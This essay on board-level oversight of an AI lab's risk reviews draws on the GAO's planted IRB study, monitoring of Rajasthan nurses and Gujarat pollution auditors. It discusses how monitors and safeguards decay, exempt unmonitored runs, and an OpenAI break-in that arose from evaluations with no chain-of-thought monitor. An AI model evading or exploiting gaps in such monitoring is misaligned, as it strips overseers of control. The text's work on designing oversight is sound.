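The list of oldest projects includes work that would never appear in a report on recent events. Age isn't a fault in itself, and some old projects will be useful monitoring tools. The directors may recognise almost none of the names, which would suggest that their board papers have been leaving these projects out.

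The directors can't tell from the number of unchanged renewals how carefully the review committee looked at each one, so they should ask to see the committee's papers for two or three of them.

For each closed warning, the report should give the reason for the decision and name the person who made it. It should also include the employee reports shared under SB 53. Executives should have no part in describing warnings that criticise them. Such a report could have shown the directors the two OpenAI employees' warning about monitoring months before the break-in.

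A fixed format makes it harder to leave out bad news. With one, the Israeli chief executive who stopped reporting his worsening figures would have had to send a page with an obvious gap. Each report should therefore include every line, even when the number is zero, and show the figures for the past four quarters beside it.

Someone who doesn't report to the research managers should compile the figures from the project register and the alert system. Internal auditors are a natural choice because, as Gomez and colleagues explain, they check a company's controls and report directly to its board. The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to make someone responsible for checking how they manage severe risks, and to give the board the results. In 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that such checks extended to how AI companies govern themselves. Executives should be able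 to comment on the page but not remove anything from it.

### Letting the directors choose a project

The directors should choose a project from the whole register, because a shortlist from management would probably contain the projects management is happy to discuss. Two days' notice gives a presenter time to read the approval and some of the logs, but leaves the team little time to tidy up.

Directors will tend to choose projects with interesting names, so the lab could let them choose three a year from its 15 high-risk projects and draw a fourth at random from the other 135. If the directors chose evenly, each high-risk project would have a 20% chance of coming before the board each year, which is high enough for its leader to keep the records in order.

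These presentations are a weak way to find dangerous projects. If one project in 20 had a serious problem, four chosen at random each year would include at least one of them in only about 19% of years. The presentations are more useful for checking the review committee, because the directors can compare what they hear with the committee's last decision. If a presenter describes a network connection that isn't in the file, the directors learn that a review missed it.

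A security engineer or an internal auditor could present to the board, rather than the committee's lead reviewer, who would be defending their own work, or the project's leader, who has even more at stake. The leader should still attend the meeting to correct mistakes, because an outsider with two days to prepare will make some.

Spending ten minutes on the figures and 20 on the project at each of four meetings would take two hours a year. The item should come first on the agenda, like the review committee's riskiest repeat reviews. If the directors have to postpone it, they should be able to do so only once.

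### Should directors look at individual projects at all?

Many executives would say that a board should set policy, appoint good managers and leave projects to them. The law partly supports this view. In *Caremark*, the court said that directors can't be expected to have detailed information about everything a company does, and Strine quotes that passage in his Blue Bell decision. Most directors also know much less about AI research than the people doing it. A director's casual question can create a week of work for a team, and if a project later goes wrong, its managers can say that the board had seen it and raised no objection.

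These are good reasons not to let the board run projects, but looking at one every quarter is closer to what a financial auditor does. An auditor checks a few invoices, without taking over the purchasing department, because it is hard to tell from a company's totals alone whether they can be trusted.

The lab should still limit what the directors can do after a presentation. They could ask the review committee to examine the project again within a month, or have the chief executive pause it if the danger seems immediate. They shouldn't set the project's conditions or approve its next version, and the minutes should record that hearing about a project doesn't mean approving it. If presentations keep revealing things that the committee missed, the board should consider replacing the committee's chair or giving its members more time.

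## Testing whether oversight still works

If a lab's review committee finds nothing wrong for a year, its approval rate can't show whether the projects were all sound or the reviewers had stopped noticing problems.

In 1984, Rowan Chlebowski published a study of one year's work by the institutional review board of an American teaching hospital. According to a summary by the National Academies, the board rejected none of the 168 new studies it reviewed, but it approved only 28% without comment. It commented on another 64% and deferred the remaining 13, in some cases because the design probably couldn't answer the research question.

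Coast IRB, a Colorado company that reviewed studies for a fee, had an even cleaner record. According to its own documents, it approved all 356 proposals it reviewed over five years, and only one of its board members' 2,492 votes was a dissent. These figures appear in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the transcript of a 2009 hearing. Daniel Dueber, Coast's chief executive, disputed the count, saying that the company had approved more studies than that and had reversed some approvals after auditing them.

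There is better evidence about Coast than its approval rate, because investigators sent it a dangerous study to see what it would do.

### GAO's fake study

A planted test is a deliberately flawed submission or report sent to reviewers to see whether they notice the flaws. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes one that GAO ran on three independent boards. GAO's investigators, who lacked medical expertise, invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a gel for women recovering from surgery. They proposed pouring a litre of the gel into each patient's abdomen and leaving it there. The active ingredient made up 2.5% of the gel, and the investigators didn't identify the rest in the papers they submitted.

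Coast's board approved the study by seven votes to none. Its minutes describe the gel as "probably very safe", and the board asked for only minor changes, such as a consent form that a fifth-grader could read. GAO had falsely claimed that the FDA had cleared the gel. Nobody at Coast searched the FDA's online database, which listed no such clearance.

According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, the doctor who led the review wondered about the FDA claim but told colleagues that the answer wouldn't change his recommendation. The board's chair said she had relied on him and hadn't read the full proposal.

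Unlike Coast, the other two boards saw the danger. One asked for the results of animal tests that the proposal mentioned, and a member of the other called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". However, none of the three questioned the researcher's forged licence, even though the copy that Coast received was dated 1990 and Virginia makes doctors renew their licences every two years.

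Dueber told the hearing that GAO had defrauded an innocent company, which had then spent more than $100,000 defending itself. He also produced an outside toxicologist's report, written the day before, that found no scientific basis for calling the gel's ingredients unsafe at the planned dose. His complaint about the forgery has some merit, since reviewers usually have to trust the papers they receive. But anyone who read the proposal could see that it left out most of the gel's contents, and the toxicologist couldn't have known what they were either.

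Joanne Less, an FDA official, made the better objection that Coast was not the only safeguard, because a device this risky would also have needed the FDA's approval. But that safeguard depended on the sponsor being honest enough to apply, and Coast had accepted a false claim that the FDA had already cleared the gel.

The FDA had inspected Coast several times before GAO's test. In March 2008 it sent Coast a warning letter because someone with only a high school education had carried out a simplified review. FDA inspectors usually follow the records of two or three studies through a board's procedures. This can show whether the board followed the required steps, but it's a poor way to find out whether its members can recognise a bad study, and GAO learned more about that from one submission.

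In April 2009 Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies, and it later closed. Its records suggested that the FDA's restrictions could affect about 300 active studies run by some 3,000 investigators, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World's *FDA Imposes Restrictions on Coast IRB due to Violations* (2009).

### How much ten tests can tell you

Dueber also asked why GAO had tested only three boards instead of 40 or 50. He was right that three are too few to judge the whole system, especially since GAO had picked boards with light paperwork. Even if it had picked them at random, one failure in three would be consistent with a failure rate anywhere from less than 1% to about 91%.

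A company that tests its own committee has the same difficulty. Suppose the invented lab plants ten faulty files in a year and the reviewers catch four. The best estimate of their catch rate is 40%, but the usual 95% interval is very wide. Its ends are the catch rates at which a result this high, or this low, would be a 2.5% fluke:

Chance of catching four or more out of ten = 2.5% if the catch rate is about 12%

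Chance of catching four or fewer out of ten = 2.5% if the catch rate is about 74%

With quarterly reviews, a problem would go undetected for an average of about two and a half months at the higher rate and 23 months at the lower one. If the reviewers caught 16 out of 40, the interval would narrow to about 25–57%. But at ten tests a year, running 40 tests would take four years, and the committee might have different members by then.

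Small tests are also bad at detecting a gradual decline. If the committee's true catch rate was 55% both last year and this year, and each year's test had ten planted faults, the number caught would still differ by at least three about a quarter of the time. The directors might therefore see a fall from seven to four and wrongly think the committee was getting worse.

Ten tests are better for detecting a committee that has almost stopped working. The lab could decide in advance that the board will order a full examination of how the reviewers work if they catch three or fewer. A committee with a true catch rate of 20% would trigger the examination about 88% of the time, and one with a rate of 60% only about 5% of the time. Setting the limit beforehand also keeps people from arguing afterwards that the missed files were unfair.

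### Planting faults inside a company

Most of the lab's tests should be of repeat reviews, where attention is most likely to fade. An auditor could copy an old project's file, change the project's name, and add a fault to the evidence. For example, the approval might allow 50 agents while the scheduler's records show 90. Some faults should be obvious and others hard to find, or the result will mostly reflect how difficult the auditor chose to make them.

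The planted faults should also involve different kinds of danger. If every planted file contains a forged signature, reviewers will learn to look for forged signatures and could do well on the test while missing an agent with far too much access. Even a varied set of tests can include only problems that someone has thought of.

If each test requires two hours from the lead reviewer, an hour from the objector, and half an hour from each of seven committee members, ten tests a year would take 65 hours, plus the auditor's time. In return, reviewers would encounter faults more often, which might help them stay alert, and they could discuss what they had missed soon after each test.

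Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not when. The auditor should block the fake project's computing accounts before the review, so that approving it can't start any real work. The results should not affect any one reviewer's pay, because with only one or two planted files each, luck would largely decide who looked careless.

Testing the response to alarms is riskier, because staff who have seen several fake alerts may assume the next real one is fake too. They should treat every alert as real until the person who runs the tests confirms it is a test. That person has to be reachable at any hour and should never warn the responders about a test beforehand.

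### How monitoring of nurses stopped working

Planted tests measure whether people can notice a problem. An experiment in the Indian state of Rajasthan shows how a monitoring system can keep working as designed while the people in charge of it make it useless. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) tested a scheme to get government nurses to come to work at rural health centres. An earlier survey had found these centres closed 56% of the time.

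Seva Mandir, a local charity, gave nurses a machine that stamped the date and time. On monitored days, nurses had to stamp a register at their centre three times. Local officials were supposed to cut the pay of anyone absent on more than half of those days in a month, and to suspend anyone who was absent that often again. In one part of the experiment, the charity monitored nurses every Monday at 33 randomly chosen single-nurse centres, while 39 similar centres served as a comparison.

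The researchers didn't rely on the stamps to measure attendance. They sent people on random, unannounced visits, and these visitors took dated photographs to prove what they had found:

| Period | Nurse present, monitored centres | Nurse present, comparison centres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May–October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| November 2006–June 2007 | 43% | 43% |

After adjustments, the gain in the first row was about 28 percentage points, with a standard error of 15 points, so the true gain could have been close to zero or twice as large. A separate group, at centres with two nurses, also attended more at first. Their gain lasted longer but had essentially disappeared by the summer of 2007.

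As nurses came to work less often, the number of absences in the official register didn't rise. Instead, the register showed more days with broken machines and more "exempt days", when a nurse supposedly had other official work. At the start, exempt days made up about 17% of monitored days and machine problems about 3%.

Some of the machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. A nurse with a broken machine didn't have to stamp, and she could get a new one only if she was at the centre to meet the charity's staff. But exempt days required the cooperation of her supervisors, who were meant to check them. The researchers asked for the supervisors' own lists and never got them. They did confirm that official meetings had not become more common. The increase in exempt days came from activities such as surveys and immunisation work, where nobody could tell whether the nurse had gone.

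Banerjee and colleagues think the health officials faced pressure from the nurses and found it easier to grant exemptions than to ask for the scheme's cancellation. Patients put little pressure on the officials to enforce it. Few nurses lost any pay in the later months, and the district's head had no grounds to discipline anyone, since on paper everybody was following the rules.

*Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, concludes that incentives quickly fail if supervisors have any discretion over them. This goes further than the evidence, because the experiment didn't compare supervisors who had discretion with supervisors who didn't. A company also needs to allow exemptions, because monitors sometimes break and some tests require safeguards to be switched off.

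Most exemption requests from AI researchers will be honest, but the person who grants them hears from the team that wants the exemption and seldom from anyone the safeguard protects. So someone outside the team's management should make the decision, and each exemption should expire within a few weeks.

The lab should also count exempt runs as unmonitored instead of leaving them out of its figures. Suppose it starts 1,000 runs in a month, of which 170 are exempt and 30 have broken monitors. It might truthfully report no violations in any monitored run, but the directors need to know that monitoring covered only 80% of the runs.

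Even when attendance rose, the nurses saw no more patients than before. The scheme measured whether they were present, which was easier than measuring whether they helped patients. A company that records only whether reviewers attended a meeting could make the same mistake.

### Auditors who reported more truthfully

A second Indian experiment had a more encouraging result. In Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must have an auditor measure their emissions during three visits a year. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement.

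The old system already had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system. It had four parts:

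- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

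Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often putting them just below it. Such false reports were 80% less common under the new system. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest people.

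Factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest factories made the biggest reductions, probably because the regulator punished extreme violations most severely. Better audits might have reduced pollution much less if nobody had acted on them.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show which part mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support each other. Auditors who still depended on the factories for work would have a reason to be lenient even with some rechecking, and randomly assigned auditors couldn't afford to take the measurements if the fee didn't cover them. The experiment also lasted only two years, so it doesn't show whether auditors and factories would eventually have found a way around the new rules.

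A pollution reading is easier to check than a judgement that an AI project is safe. Two careful, honest reviewers could disagree about whether an agent should have access to a server, but they should agree on which model the project uses, how many agents it runs and what those agents can access. Each year, the lab could have a second team recheck these facts in 12 of its 60 high-risk reviews, chosen at random after the first reviewer has finished.

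### Who checks the checkers

American medical research has had inspectors for decades, but they visit few of the institutional review boards (IRBs) that oversee it. In 2023 GAO counted about 2,300 IRBs in the United States, run by some 1,800 organisations. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, so inspecting every board once would take about 17 years. The HHS Office for Human Research Protections aimed for only three or four routine inspections a year. At that rate it would need at least 450 years to visit every organisation once.

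These averages make the neglect look a little worse than it is, because some boards don't review research under the FDA's authority and both agencies also inspect boards after complaints. But neither agency had worked out how many inspections it needed.

GAO made four recommendations. It asked the research protection office to improve its data on how many studies IRBs review, and asked both agencies to assess every year whether they were inspecting enough IRBs. The fourth was to bring experts together to find ways of measuring how well IRBs protect people, which neither agency had ever assessed. The methods GAO suggested included having outsiders audit IRB meetings, surveying researchers and the people they study, and planting mock protocols to test IRBs.

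HHS agreed and asked its advisory committee on human research protections about measurement. The committee made recommendations in October 2023. The two agencies then formed a working group and asked 21 other federal bodies what they thought of the recommendations. As of GAO's latest published update, from June 2024, they were still collecting opinions and had not reported adopting any measure.

The FDA made more progress on inspections. In 2024 it reported that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but had received less than 5% of its recent IRB inspections. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least every five years. Inspecting all boards that often would take more than 300 inspections a year, about three times what it can manage. The research protection office said it would take two or three years to get the process for choosing which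 boards to inspect right. GAO still lists all four recommendations as open, though it considers the ones on FDA inspections and measuring effectiveness partly complete.

People may also mistake registration for inspection. In its 2009 investigation, GAO registered a fictitious IRB with HHS and listed a three-legged dog as its president. A real company sent this board a study to approve. One of the genuine boards told GAO that a related HHS approval had made GAO's fake device company seem more credible. HHS replied that it was only keeping a list, and its research protection office later added a warning to its website. Similarly, an entry in an AI company's project register doesn't mean anyone has examined the project properly.

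### Signs that oversight is weakening

Between tests, the lab can watch for changes in figures that it mostly has already:

| Sign | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer minutes per review | Add up meeting and preparation time, and divide by the number of reviews | Good preparation shortens meetings, and a reviewer can spend an hour on a file without thinking about it |
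| Fewer renewals with changes | Find the share of renewals that add a condition, shorten the permission or correct the file | Projects may have improved, or reviewers may add pointless conditions to raise the figure |
| More overdue reviews | Compare the register's dates with the committee's decisions every month | A committee can clear the backlog by rubber-stamping |
| More exemptions | Count postponed reviews, extended expiry dates and disabled safeguards, with the name of whoever agreed | People may stop recording them |
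| Slower decisions on warnings | Record the time from each warning to a written decision, and report the slowest as well as the median | Dismissing every warning at once gives an excellent result |
| Fewer monitors confirmed to be running | Send a harmless test event through each monitor every day and count the alerts | A monitor may recognise the test event and miss everything else, and work without a monitor won't appear |

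No single figure is much use without the others. If overdue reviews fall from 12 to none in a month while the average review shrinks from 15 minutes to six, the committee has probably cleared its backlog by reading less. In Rajasthan, someone who looked only at recorded absences would have missed the collapse in attendance, but could have seen it by also counting exempt days and broken machines.

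Software should collect as many of these figures as possible. The lab shouldn't set targets for them, but an unexpected change in one is a good reason to read some files.

The daily monitor check is probably the most valuable test for an AI company, because it takes little work and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. It would not have been enough at OpenAI before July 2026, because the evaluations that led to the break-in had no chain-of-thought monitor to check. A company therefore needs to compare its list of working monitors with its computing records as well as with the register.

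### Internal auditors, outside auditors and investigators

Internal auditors are best placed to run planted tests because they know what a normal file looks like, can read confidential logs, and can work throughout the year. Gomez and colleagues, in their December 2025 proposal for internal audit at AI companies, considered what auditors should examine, how often, how much sensitive information they should see, and whether they should be employees, outsiders or a mixture. A mixture makes sense for the lab, because employees could run the tests while an outside specialist helped design faults that the reviewers wouldn't expect.

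The weakness of internal auditors is that they work for the company they are checking. Reporting to the board gives them some protection from executives, but they may still hope for another job in the company or get used to its habits.

Outside auditors have less to fear from a project's leaders and can compare one company with another. But if executives choose them, negotiate their fee and decide whether to rehire them, they are in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors under the old system. The board's safety committee should choose the auditor and agree on a fixed fee for several years. A different firm could recheck a random sample of the work.

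On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The accord has no penalties for a company that misses these dates. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because companies must name auditors a month before the standards those auditors will presumably have to apply are due. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with a firm it expects to be lenient. Public deadlines still put some pressure on companies, since outsiders can see which ones haven't named an auditor.

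The six companies could copy more of the Gujarat experiment by paying into a common fund, which would set the fees and assign auditors by lot from a list of qualified firms. The companies would probably object that a randomly chosen auditor might also work for a competitor, and that few firms know enough about AI research. Both are real problems, but each company could remove firms with a conflict of interest from the list before the draw.

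Incident investigators start with a known failure, so they can trace it through the logs and ask why each safeguard missed it. They often find causes that routine auditors would never have looked for. But they begin only after the harm has occurred, and they can't tell from a single incident how often reviewers catch problems that never become public.

The terms of an investigation also limit what investigators can find. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave access to METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Their investigation lasted six days, and its scope excluded the staff decisions of May and June, which matter most for judging OpenAI's oversight.

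After an incident, a lab's lawyers are worried and its engineers are busy, so it has strong reasons to want a short, narrow investigation. The lab should therefore agree on terms with an outside investigator before any incident happens. The contract should let the investigator choose the period to examine, interview staff without their managers, ask for more time, and publish a list of any requests the lab refused.
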